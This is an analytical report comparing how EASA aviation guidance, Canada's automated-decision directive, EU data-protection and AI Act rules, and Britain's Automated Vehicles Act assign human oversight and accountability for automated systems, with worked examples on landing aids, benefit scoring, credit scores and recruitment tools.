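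Developers first define the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the model must work. They collect data that represents those conditions and divide it into separate sets for training, tuning and testing. After training, they measure the model's performance on the test data and check how it responds to small changes and adverse conditions. They check it again after converting it to run on the aircraft's hardware, since the conversion can change its behaviour. EASA draws the process as a W because it adds a second cycle of development and checking to the V-shaped diagram that engineers use for ordinary systems.

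One learning objective is to "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds". A generalisation bound is an upper limit on how much worse a model may do on new data than on the data used to develop it. As an invented example, suppose a model misses the runway in 0.5% of its training images. A useful bound might show with high confidence that it will miss the runway in no more than 1% of new images from the same conditions. The bound would not apply to snow-covered runways if the operational design domain left out snow.

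Explainability is a system's ability to give people understandable and relevant information about how it produced a result. Engineers and accident investigators need technical detail, while a pilot needs an explanation they can use in the time available. One of EASA's objectives is that the person receiving an explanation can use it to judge whether a decision is appropriate.

Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept AI recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct. A company should therefore include wrong advice accompanied by explanations when it tests this objective with pilots.

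The human factors objectives include designing the system to minimise errors in teamwork. If an AI system replaces one of two people who checked each other's work, EASA expects the new procedure to be at least as effective as the old one. That is a good standard because a company can test it, for example by planting errors in a simulator and comparing how many the two-person team and the human-AI team catch.

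Issue 02 also includes an objective, listed under ethics, that companies ensure a system "bears no risk of creating over-reliance". The evidence from medicine suggests that probably no useful adviser could meet this literally. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show the agency moving over-reliance to the human factors objectives, where designers can aim to measure and reduce it.

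When developers can't fully explain or verify a model, they may have to add a separate layer of protection, such as a monitor that watches the model's output and switches to a conventional backup if something looks wrong. EASA considers such protection more likely to be necessary at higher AI levels and for more critical functions. It can make up for gaps in learning assurance or explainability, but not for a missing safety assessment.

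### Worked example: a camera that finds the runway

One of EASA's use cases is a visual landing system from the company Daedalean for small private aircraft. A neural network finds the runway in images from a forward-facing camera, and conventional software calculates how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path. The pilot sees the result on a display, much like the guidance from a radio-based landing system.

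The neural network helps gather and analyse information but doesn't propose a course of action, so EASA classifies the system as Level 1A. EASA only partly applied its guidance to the use cases, so the table fills in some steps by assuming that a safety assessment has given the network assurance level C.

| Step | What it involves for the landing system |
|---|---|
| Identify the user and the task | A pilot who chooses a runway and lands by sight |
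| Define the operating conditions | Hard-surface runways, in daylight and in weather clear enough to fly by sight |
| Set the AI level | 1A, because the pilot makes every decision and flies the aircraft |
| Set the assurance level | C, the highest that EASA will accept for this kind of learning |
| Prepare the data | Images of many runways across the declared conditions, with the test images kept separate |
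| Verify the model | Performance on the test images, a generalisation bound, and tests of stability and robustness |
| Monitor it in flight | A measure of uncertainty, and a warning when the images or results fall outside approved limits |

At level D, Daedalean could apparently choose whether to supply the generalisation bound and the in-flight monitoring. Either way, its system produces a measure of uncertainty and a validity flag with every output.

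Connecting the system to the autopilot would raise its AI level. If the pilot could check and override everything, the system would become Level 2A and have to meet the additional human factors objectives. With less oversight, it could reach Level 3. The neural network would be the same in each version, as with the X-ray program in the three hospitals.

Using the system in cloud would make an error more dangerous without changing the AI level, which would still be 1A because the system would only display information. A pilot landing by sight can compare the display with the runway outside, and in the medical experiments, people rejected wrong advice more often when they found no support for it. In cloud, the pilot may not see the runway until shortly before landing. Because of the greater danger, a new safety assessment might well put the network at level B or A, which EASA would not currently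 approve.

### The rules proposed since 2025

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, which adapt the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) described them as the first part of a two-stage proposal, open for comment for three months. The rules would turn much of the guidance for Levels 1 and 2 into detailed specifications.

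According to 120magl, the rules would not cover systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that keep learning in operation, or hybrid AI with a high safety impact. For the systems they do cover, companies would classify each hazard on a five-step scale from fatalities to no effect, estimate its likelihood, and derive an assurance level from the two.

EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect these general specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation, such as aircraft design and air traffic control. It had apparently not appeared by September, when EASA's list of its recent AI work included only the first proposal. Until the second is published, a company can see what evidence EASA wants but not exactly how that evidence will fit into the approval process for its product.

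The guidance is now ahead of the rules. In June, EASA (2026) released proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper for ten weeks of comment. The proposal extends the method to Level 3 and also covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit facts and rules.

Level 3 requires a new approach to oversight because there may be nobody watching in real time. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two options in the draft. With remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. With delegated oversight, a separate system monitors the main one. Remote oversight fails if the AI system doesn't detect a problem and so never raises the alert. Delegated oversight avoids this failure only if the overseer doesn't share the main system's weaknesses, which was also the condition for the army truck's backup.

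The draft would also relax the ban on lowering assurance levels. If a company can show that its AI system makes operations safer overall, an EASA board could lower the required level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures or below a fixed minimum. This would correct a bias in certification, which traditionally counts the harm from a system's failures but not the accidents it prevents. However, the company would need good evidence of the benefit before the system is in use, which is difficult to get. Running the system in "shadow operations", where nobody acts on its outputs, would supply some of that evidence, but it wouldn't show how pilots behave once they rely on the system.

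### Tools whose output is fully checked

Engineers also use AI tools for tasks such as writing software or analysing test results. These tools may need qualification, the formal process of showing that a tool is reliable enough for its task. In its September 2026 paper, EASA stated that a tool may not need this if its output is "fully and independently verified". If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk.

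This fits the model of expected harm, in which a tool's own error rate hardly matters if a check catches nearly every error. But the rule's reliability depends on how many errors the check catches. Physicians caught few of CORA's errors, so an engineer reading AI-generated work and signing it shouldn't count as full verification. Tan writes that recorded human acceptance "does not by itself establish" that the work is correct.

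Tan gives an example of what a stronger check could look like, from an analysis of part of an aircraft wing. An AI system wrote a program to generate the part's geometry. The program had to pass 23 automatic checks chosen in advance, and it passed them all. Later calculations gave acceptable stress figures, but there wasn't enough evidence that the figures would hold in a finer computer model, so the process referred them to an engineer instead of passing them. Even these checks could catch only the errors that the people who wrote them had thought to specify.

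Using a second AI system as the checker is less convincing. Tan cites research that found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models, including models from different companies.

### Objections from pilots and industry

Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reports concerns from unnamed experts that compliance will require significant investment, especially from companies with few resources. EASA replies that the burden depends on the risk. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, the agency said its framework would let low-risk applications advance faster and reserve stronger measures for critical ones.

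Companies planning AI that does more than assist people may be the most affected. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, or at 3B before 2050. He advises training organisations to concentrate on Level 1 for now.

Aviation professionals surveyed by the agency also feared that human abilities would decline if AI took over tasks, and a majority wanted robust regulation, according to Airport Industry-News' *EASA releases research survey on AI ethics in aviation*. Issue 02 requires companies to assess the risk of skill loss and provide training to reduce it. Skill loss matters for oversight because pilots who rarely fly an approach unaided may become worse at noticing when the guidance is wrong.

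The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, raised a more basic objection, telling Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers. It warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. EASA replied that it is limiting how critical AI systems may be, prohibiting learning during operation, and requiring designs that let operators understand a system's limits and intervene safely.

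Those measures address the danger but not the association's objection to giving an AI system any authority. Level 2B gives it some by definition, so the association could accept that level only by changing its position. However, the experiments with physicians suggest that the danger would remain even if pilots stayed the sole decision-makers.

The association and EASA also disagree about opaque models. The association considers a system unsuitable for safety-critical use if people can't understand and trace how it reaches its decisions. EASA wants developers to explain as much as practicable, but would accept some remaining opacity if a backup or monitor controls the risk. EASA's position seems reasonable for a landing display used in clear weather, when the pilot can see the runway. The position is harder to defend for a virtual co-pilot, because a pilot who can't tell why the system made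 a decision may have no other way to judge whether to override it.

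## Canada's federal government: an impact score that sets human involvement

Canada's federal government scores automated systems on how much they could affect people, then uses the score to determine whether a system may make final decisions. The score comes from a compulsory questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019. EASA and the US military start with what a system will do and work out how much evidence it needs, whereas Canada starts with the system's potential impact and uses that to limit its authority.

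### Which systems the directive covers

The directive concerns administrative decisions, which are official decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as granting a permit or opening an investigation into someone's conduct. According to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers any system that makes such a decision or helps an official to make one. It therefore covers a program that only summarises an applicant's file if an officer uses the summary to judge eligibility. Covering both kinds of system avoids arguments about when a recommendation has become a decision, which are important in European law.

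The directive covers AI as well as rules that officials write by hand, as long as the system assists or replaces human judgement. It doesn't cover a program that rejects applicants under 18 when a regulation clearly sets that age limit. It also excludes spam filters and chatbots that direct people to government websites. It applies to pilot projects once their results affect real people, but not to laboratory research.

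About 97 federal institutions must comply. The Canada Revenue Agency, the Canadian Armed Forces and national security systems are exempt. Systems that predate April 2020 are also exempt, unless a department significantly changes what they do or whom they affect.

### How the scoring works

As of May 2026, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Answers to the risk questions add up to a raw impact score of at most 169.

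| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Examples of what the questions cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, effects on people with disabilities |
| System | 9 | 17 | What the system can do, who developed it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision and service |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health and finances, and how long they last |
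| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security classification, bias |

The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, and are worth up to 77 points. A department deducts 15% from its raw score if it earns at least 80% of these points (62 or more), and nothing otherwise. The impact level depends on the final score as a percentage of 169.

| Level | Score | Impact | Typical duration |
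|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | Brief and reversible |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | Short-term and probably reversible |
| III | 51–75% | High | Ongoing and hard to reverse |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high | Permanent |

Because the score is a sum, a low score in one area can offset a high score in another. A system with the worst possible answer to every impact question, and no points elsewhere, would score 52 out of 169, or 31%, which puts it at Level II. Such a system is unlikely, because one that seriously affects people will usually handle their personal information and so get points for data. Still, the US military's method is safer in this respect, because it grades a possible death as Catastrophic however well the equipment does on other questions.

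### A few points across a cut-off

In a hypothetical example, a department wants a system to approve or refuse applications for a disability benefit. The system has a raw score of 84 and a mitigation score of 61. The department decides to use data from several sources instead of one, a change that added 4 points in a 2023 version of the questionnaire. Later, it improves its safeguards enough to gain one mitigation point and completes a new assessment.

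| Version | Raw score | Mitigation score | Final score | Level | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source of data | 84 | 61 | 84 (49.7%) | II | The system |
| Several sources of data | 88 | 61 | 88 (52.1%) | III | Only a person |
| One more mitigation point | 88 | 62 | 74.8 (44.3%) | II | The system |

The first change stops the system from making the final decision, and the second allows it to do so again. The deduction is large enough to move any Level III raw score of 99 or less down to Level II.

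That is a large allowance for mitigation in general. Some of these measures, such as checking that data is representative, could prevent wrong refusals, but others, such as a privacy assessment, are worthwhile without making a refusal more likely to be right. In the model of expected harm, a department could remove the reviewer without reducing either the error rate or the loss from each error.

### What each level requires

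The table summarises the requirements in the directive's 2023 text.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal | Same as Level II | At least two experts, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Same as Level III |
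| Explanation | General explanation of common results | Explanation to each person refused | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Analysis by gender and other characteristics | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Plans for an outage | None | None | Required | Required |
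| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |
| Final decision | System may decide | System may decide | Person must decide | Person must decide |

At every level, departments must also consult their lawyers, test for bias, monitor results and tell people how to challenge a decision.

At Level III and above, a person must make the final decision, and the process must include specific points at which people intervene. The directive sets no minimum share of the system's errors that these people should catch, although in the experiments on human checking, people often caught only a small share.

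These requirements have probably changed in some details. The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed extending notice and basic training to Level I, and requiring a senior official's approval at Levels I and II. People would be able to override the system at every level, and at Levels III and IV they would also have to review its output for accuracy and appropriateness. The section numbers in the 2026 description of the questionnaire match neither the 2023 text nor this proposal, so the current wording must differ somewhat from both. The 2023 text and the proposal both put the requirement for a human decision-maker at Level III.

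In the army truck example, engineers could choose automatic braking as long as they did the extra analysis. In Canada, the impact score comes first, so a department with a Level III system can't let it make final decisions, however accurate it is. The department would first have to lower the score, either through the 15% deduction or by changing the project. One such change is to give the system less to do, so authority also affects the score to some extent.

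### From answers to obligations: work permits

The federal immigration department (IRCC) used this approach for two tools that help process work permit applications from people already in Canada. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) describes tools that apply rules written by staff, without machine learning. They identify routine applications and automatically find those applicants eligible. Officers fully assess all the others. For every application, an officer checks whether the applicant is admissible to Canada and makes the final decision. The tools can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal.

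IRCC's answers added up to 52 points on the version of the questionnaire then in use.

| Area | Answers that added points | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons and risk profile | Very high stakes (4), intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation (3), poor service without the tools (2) | 9 |
| Decision | Immigration services | 1 |
| Impact | Use of judgement or discretion (4), developed by a different part of IRCC (4), partial automation (2), a task people would not otherwise do (2), effects lasting months or longer (2), reversible effects (1), little or no impact in five areas (5) | 20 |
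| Data | Personal information (4), several sources (4), links to other systems (4), sensitive data (3), direct effect on the people whose data it uses (2), audio and text files (2), control and collection of data (3) | 22 |

This put the tools at Level II, so IRCC had to arrange a peer review, post a notice, analyse the effects on different groups, document the tools and explain refusals to applicants. It didn't need special approval to operate them. Officers didn't have to make the final decisions either, but IRCC chose to keep them in that role.

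IRCC rated the stakes as very high but expected little or no impact on applicants' rights, dignity, health or finances, reasoning that the tools couldn't cause harm because they could only approve. This is too optimistic because applicants whom the tools don't approve have to wait for an officer's full assessment. Rules that favoured some groups would therefore make the others wait longer. The Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed asking departments whether people would be worse off if the tool wasn't used on their case.

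The duty to explain also conflicts somewhat with IRCC's wish to keep its rules confidential. At Level II, an explanation of a refusal must include the criteria the system used. IRCC wrote that it may withhold the rules to protect the integrity of the immigration system. It could describe the criteria in general terms, but a refused applicant might not learn why the tools classified the case as complex.

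As a safeguard, IRCC checks whether officers reach the same conclusions on eligibility as the tools. This is a good test only if those officers don't already know the tools' conclusions. In normal processing, officers receive a spreadsheet showing how the tools sorted each application, though IRCC trains them not to be influenced by it.

A newer tool for extending study permits gives officers less information. According to Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025), officers receive no information about the system's analysis. The tool had a raw score of 58 and a mitigation score of 69, and was also at Level II. With the 2026 maximum scores, it would earn the 15% deduction, which would lower its impact score from 34% to 29% but keep it at Level II.

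### Coverage and compliance

IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* gives some idea of how much the directive covers, though the list is undated and doesn't include the study permit extension tool. IRCC had assessed eight of the nine automated decision tools on the list. It didn't have to assess the ninth, which handles electronic travel authorisations, because that tool was built before assessments became compulsory. Yet that tool is one of only two on the list that can make a final approval, so the exemption for older systems can leave out a system with more authority than most of those assessed.

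The list also includes nine tools that assign applications to officers. IRCC marked four of them as not requiring an assessment, reasoning that such tools neither make nor recommend a decision. Whether they require one depends on how they sort applications. The Secretariat's scope guide excludes sorting by simple legal criteria such as age, but covers systems that use rules based on officials' judgement to assist with a decision. In its list, IRCC discloses only that the four tools use "file properties" and rules that officers developed.

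In IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question, the department reported that it had published seven assessments. At least four were at Level II. Under the 2023 text, Level II is the highest level that requires neither special approval nor a human decision-maker. That gives departments a reason to stay below Level III, but it doesn't show that IRCC scored its tools too low, because tools that can only approve applications may well belong at Level II.

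Departments must publish an assessment before a system goes into use. On 21 January 2022, IRCC published the assessment for its tool that sorts visitor visa applications. Three days later, IRCC (2022) announced that it was extending the tool to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada, so it had apparently used the tool on some of them before publishing the assessment. The directive may have allowed this, since it exempts older systems. The Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* examined peer review and the timing of publication, among other issues.

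Published scores are also hard to compare. One employment insurance tool scored 30 and was at Level I, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. Another scored 27 but was at Level II in a separate Government of Canada assessment, probably because the department used a different version of the questionnaire. The questionnaire has grown from 51 risk questions in the Secretariat's May 2024 version to 65. Secretariat staff call it a work in progress, according to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

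### Departments score themselves

The main criticism is that the department that wants to use a tool also scores it. Many answers require judgement, such as whether the stakes are "very high" or an effect is moderate. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, said in parliamentary testimony (openparliament.ca) that departments had looked for a standard they needed to meet, but that nobody had developed one.

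The instructions make underscoring easier by requiring departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, where a low score earns less credit, but not for risk questions, where it can understate the risk. In the disability benefit example, not knowing the answer to one 4-point risk question would lower the score from 88 to 84, and the system could then make final decisions.

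Peer review provides an outside check for systems at Level II and above. The Secretariat's 2024 proposals would have reviewers examine the questionnaire as well as the system. However, a department that wrongly scores its system at Level I doesn't need a peer review, so the error could go undetected. The department also chooses the reviewer, who may work elsewhere in the federal government.

Publishing the answers also helps, because outsiders can question individual ones, as they did with IRCC's claim that its tools had almost no impact. But they can judge only what the department discloses, which doesn't include confidential rules.

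In the fourth review of the directive, the Secretariat responded to concerns about compliance by proposing that the assistant deputy minister responsible for a program approve its assessment. Before the system went into use, this official would also send the Secretariat a signed summary of how the system met the directive, and the Secretariat would publish an annual overview. The 2026 description of the questionnaire mentions a duty to approve assessments, so the government appears to have adopted at least that part of the proposal.

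A signature makes a senior official accountable for the score, much as US military officials must accept the remaining risk of a weapon. But it isn't an independent check, because the official who signs also runs the program that wants the system. The Secretariat could test the scores better by having other people rescore a random sample of assessments, including some at Level I, and publishing how often the level changed.

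## European Union law: when a recommendation counts as a decision

Canada's directive applies whether a system makes a decision or only helps an official make one. European Union law gives people special rights when software alone makes the decision, so companies and courts have to work out when a recommendation counts as a decision. The two relevant laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects people whose personal data an organisation uses, and the AI Act, which puts duties on the companies that supply and use AI systems.

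### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A company might try to avoid this rule by leaving the final decision to an employee or another company. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered such an arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA.

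SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she took the authority to court.

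Article 22 applies only to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have serious enough effects. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include a credit score, and SCHUFA's scoring was clearly automated. As for the effects, the German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU concluded that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it.

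The court's main supporting argument was that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, neither company could have been made to give OQ a full explanation. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but said that it decided nothing. The lender made the decision but generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score. This argument is weaker when an employer or bank runs its own scoring tool, because it can find out how the tool works.

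The ruling has large consequences for credit agencies because Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The GDPR allows an automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. People can then ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. They also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The law firm Michalsons notes that the case went back to the German court, which had to decide whether a German law authorised the scoring. That court had already expressed serious doubts, because the law regulated the use of scores and not their calculation.

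In February 2025, the CJEU explained what "meaningful information" requires in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the agency had used her data. The agency could not meet this requirement by giving her a complex formula, but it might do so by telling her how different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. SCHUFA's flat refusal to disclose its factors would be hard to defend under this ruling.

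### Which systems the AI Act exempts

The AI Act mostly classifies a system by its intended purpose, before anyone has used it. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including recruitment, credit scoring and visa applications. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose and so doesn't change its class. A provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, therefore can't make the system low-risk just by requiring a person to sign off.

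Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in a report.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading. It must not replace or influence the earlier assessment unless a person properly reviews the case.
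- It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions relevant to a claim for benefits.

The reasoning is that such a system doesn't materially influence the outcome. A provider needs to meet only one condition and doesn't have to assess the remaining risk separately. But the European Commission wants the conditions read narrowly. A system that scores or ranks applications, or labels documents as more or less useful, does more than a procedural task. One that proposes a substantially different answer isn't improving a person's work. A system that recommends an outcome in a specific case does more than prepare for the decision. The CJEU likewise refused to treat SCHUFA's score as merely preparatory.

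A listed system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their reliability or performance at work. This covers almost any system that scores applicants, and it can also cover a system that only checks past decisions. The draft guidelines give the example of a tool that looks for deviations from a company's usual hiring patterns but also evaluates the personal characteristics of the company's recruiters.

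Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify, but they must write down their reasons and register the system in an EU database. The authorities can reclassify the system and impose penalties. Providers can't avoid the rules by dividing a tool into harmless-looking parts, because the guidelines treat parts that jointly influence a decision as one system.

The exemption covers only the uses listed in Annex III. The Act has a separate high-risk category for products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. The X-ray program would probably fall into that category even in the first hospital, where it only informs the doctor.

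### What oversight the Act requires

*Article 14*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's oversight rules, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and context. This is close to Engin's proposal to vary oversight within the high-risk tier, but the Act has no scale for autonomy and doesn't specify how much oversight a given level of autonomy requires.

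The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since professionals in the hiring and lending experiment followed a biased model as readily as a fair one despite a warning. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act focuses too much on providers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. They want technical standards to draw on research into how people use AI, and they want both providers and users to be accountable.

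Under the text in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, organisations that use a system, called deployers, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Dividing duties between provider and deployer makes sense, but some causes of poor oversight involve both. A provider can't control how many applications a recruiter has to review in an hour, and a deployer usually can't redesign a screen that shows the score before the CV. The Act doesn't require either to measure what share of errors the recruiter catches.

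Deployers take on a provider's duties if they change a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. An employer would do this, for example, by using a general chatbot to rank job applicants when the chatbot's provider has clearly ruled out such uses. According to the European Commission, a brief disclaimer in the terms of service won't protect the provider if its marketing or examples promote those uses.

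The strictest check applies to remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing a feature such as the face with a database. A deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second person adds little if the same resemblance misleads both. EU or national law can also waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do some of the greatest harm.

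### One recruitment tool in three versions

Suppose an employer receives 200 applications for a job and uses an AI tool to process them. The tool might only format the applications, it might rank the candidates for a recruiter, or it might reject some of them by itself.

| What the tool does | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Formats applications | Normally doesn't apply | Exempt, but the provider must document and register it |
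| Ranks candidates | Applies if the ranking effectively decides who advances | High-risk |
| Rejects candidates | Applies, so the employer needs one of the three exceptions | High-risk |

The formatting tool extracts each applicant's qualifications and puts them in a database that recruiters can search. The European Commission considers a tool of this kind exempt because it has no material impact on recruitment. But this is true only if the tool is accurate. If it fails to recognise a foreign qualification in 3% of the applications, a recruiter who searches for that qualification won't find those six people or read their applications, even though nobody has scored or rejected them. In the model of expected harm, the detection share for these errors is close to zero.

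The ranking tool is high-risk under the AI Act even if recruiters can override it. The exemption doesn't apply because the tool evaluates people using their personal data. Its status under the GDPR depends on what the recruiters do. In 2018, European data protection authorities adopted guidelines that require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A recruiter who reads all 200 applications and uses the ranking as a second opinion would probably meet that standard. If the recruiter reads only the top 20, the tool has in effect rejected the other 180, even if the employer describes the ranking as advice.

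The tool that rejects applicants needs an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR. Consent is doubtful because applicants may feel they can't refuse. Under the 2018 guidelines, automated shortlisting may be necessary when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications, but 200 is manageable. The AI Act requires people to be able to oversee the tool and reverse its output, but it doesn't prohibit the tool or require a person to approve each rejection, so the GDPR is the stricter law here.

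### When the duties apply

The AI Act's high-risk duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under existing safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

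Systems already on the market by the relevant date, and further copies of the same model, are covered by the high-risk requirements only if their design later changes significantly. A provider that first sells its ranking tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it without meeting those requirements, as long as the design stays essentially unchanged. This gives providers a reason to launch early and avoid major improvements afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Aviation will follow its own timetable because EASA is adapting the Act's requirements separately.

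The Commission published its draft guidelines in May 2026, after missing its original deadline of 2 February, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Consultation ran until 23 July, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the final version was due by the end of the year. The guidelines won't be binding, because only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. They cover only classification, and separate guidelines will deal with the duties, including human oversight.

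Until December 2027, a rejected job applicant in the EU must rely mainly on the GDPR and discrimination law. Because of the delay, it matters more whether Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that a person formally makes.

### Formal authority and actual influence

A bank employee can have full authority to approve a loan and still refuse nearly everyone with a low score. In the SCHUFA judgment, the court addressed this by examining what lenders do with the score. The European Commission takes a similar approach to software for managing workers, counting as a "decision" one that a manager formally makes while relying significantly on the system. This approach is more realistic than checking who formally made the decision, but it requires evidence that the score or system influenced the outcome.

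OQ's case was unusually easy on this point. The legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how banks used the scores. The CJEU didn't set a minimum level of influence, so a court that found banks refused 70% of low-scoring applicants would have to decide for itself whether the banks were drawing "strongly" on the score.

Even a very high refusal rate doesn't prove that a score influenced the decisions. Suppose 200 people with low scores apply to a bank, which refuses 190 of them. If its employees would have refused 180 of the same people based on their income and debts alone, the score may have changed only 10 outcomes. If they would have refused only 60, the score changed at least 130. The refusal rate is 95% in both cases, and a rejected applicant knows about only one refusal, so they can't tell which case applies.

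The bank could find out by hiding the score from its employees in a random sample of applications and comparing their decisions. Canada's tool for extending study permits already withholds its analysis from officers, which also prevents the analysis from influencing them. But a bank has little reason to run this test if the result could bring its scoring under Article 22, so a data protection authority or court would be better placed to demand it. Simpler records, such as how long employees spend on each application and whether they open the supporting documents, could at least show when review is purely nominal.

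Under the judgment, SCHUFA, which supplies the score, would have legal duties that depend on how its clients use it, and it may not be able to observe that. SCHUFA could send the same score to one bank that follows it automatically and to another that treats it as a minor factor. The score would be an automated decision in the first case and perhaps not in the second. To be safe, an agency would have to treat all its scores as decisions or monitor how clients use them.

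The AI Act avoids much of this difficulty by classifying systems according to their task. An inspector can see whether a tool ranks people without knowing how often recruiters agree with it. This makes the classification somewhat inaccurate in both directions, since a ranking that recruiters ignore is high-risk and a formatting tool that hides six applicants is exempt. That inaccuracy seems acceptable for deciding which systems need testing before sale, because the provider can't yet know how every customer will use the tool.

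Influence is also a poor measure of whether human review helps. If Article 22 depended on override rates alone, an employer could escape it by telling recruiters to overrule 30% of the rankings at random, which would leave applicants no better off. To measure the benefit of review, an authority would have to test recruiters on cases where it knows the tool is wrong, as with the doctors using the X-ray program.

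## Self-driving cars in Britain: moving legal responsibility from driver to company

A European court may have to work out afterwards whether a person or software made a decision. British law settles this in advance for self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car to drive itself in stated conditions. While the car is driving itself, a named company is legally responsible for how it drives, and the person in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for it. The Act is meant to move accountability at the same moment as control. The authorisation rules aren't in force yet, so no car in Britain has been authorised under them.

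### The self-driving test

A car passes the self-driving test if it has a feature intended to let it travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. A car travels autonomously if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car therefore fails if it is safe only because an alert person could grab the wheel, even if that person rarely has to. This seems wise, because people often missed errors in the experiments on human checking. The Act also makes it an offence to market driver assistance in a way that could make people think they needn't watch the road.

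A car can pass the test on motorways but fail it in a town centre, so the authorisation has to specify where and in what circumstances each feature may drive. EASA's operational design domain sets similar limits for a learned model. The authorisation also has to name an "authorised self-driving entity", the company with general responsibility for making sure the car continues to pass.

Some features need a "user-in-charge", a person in the car who is in a position to take control. Others don't need one, so the car may carry only passengers or travel empty.

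### A motorway journey

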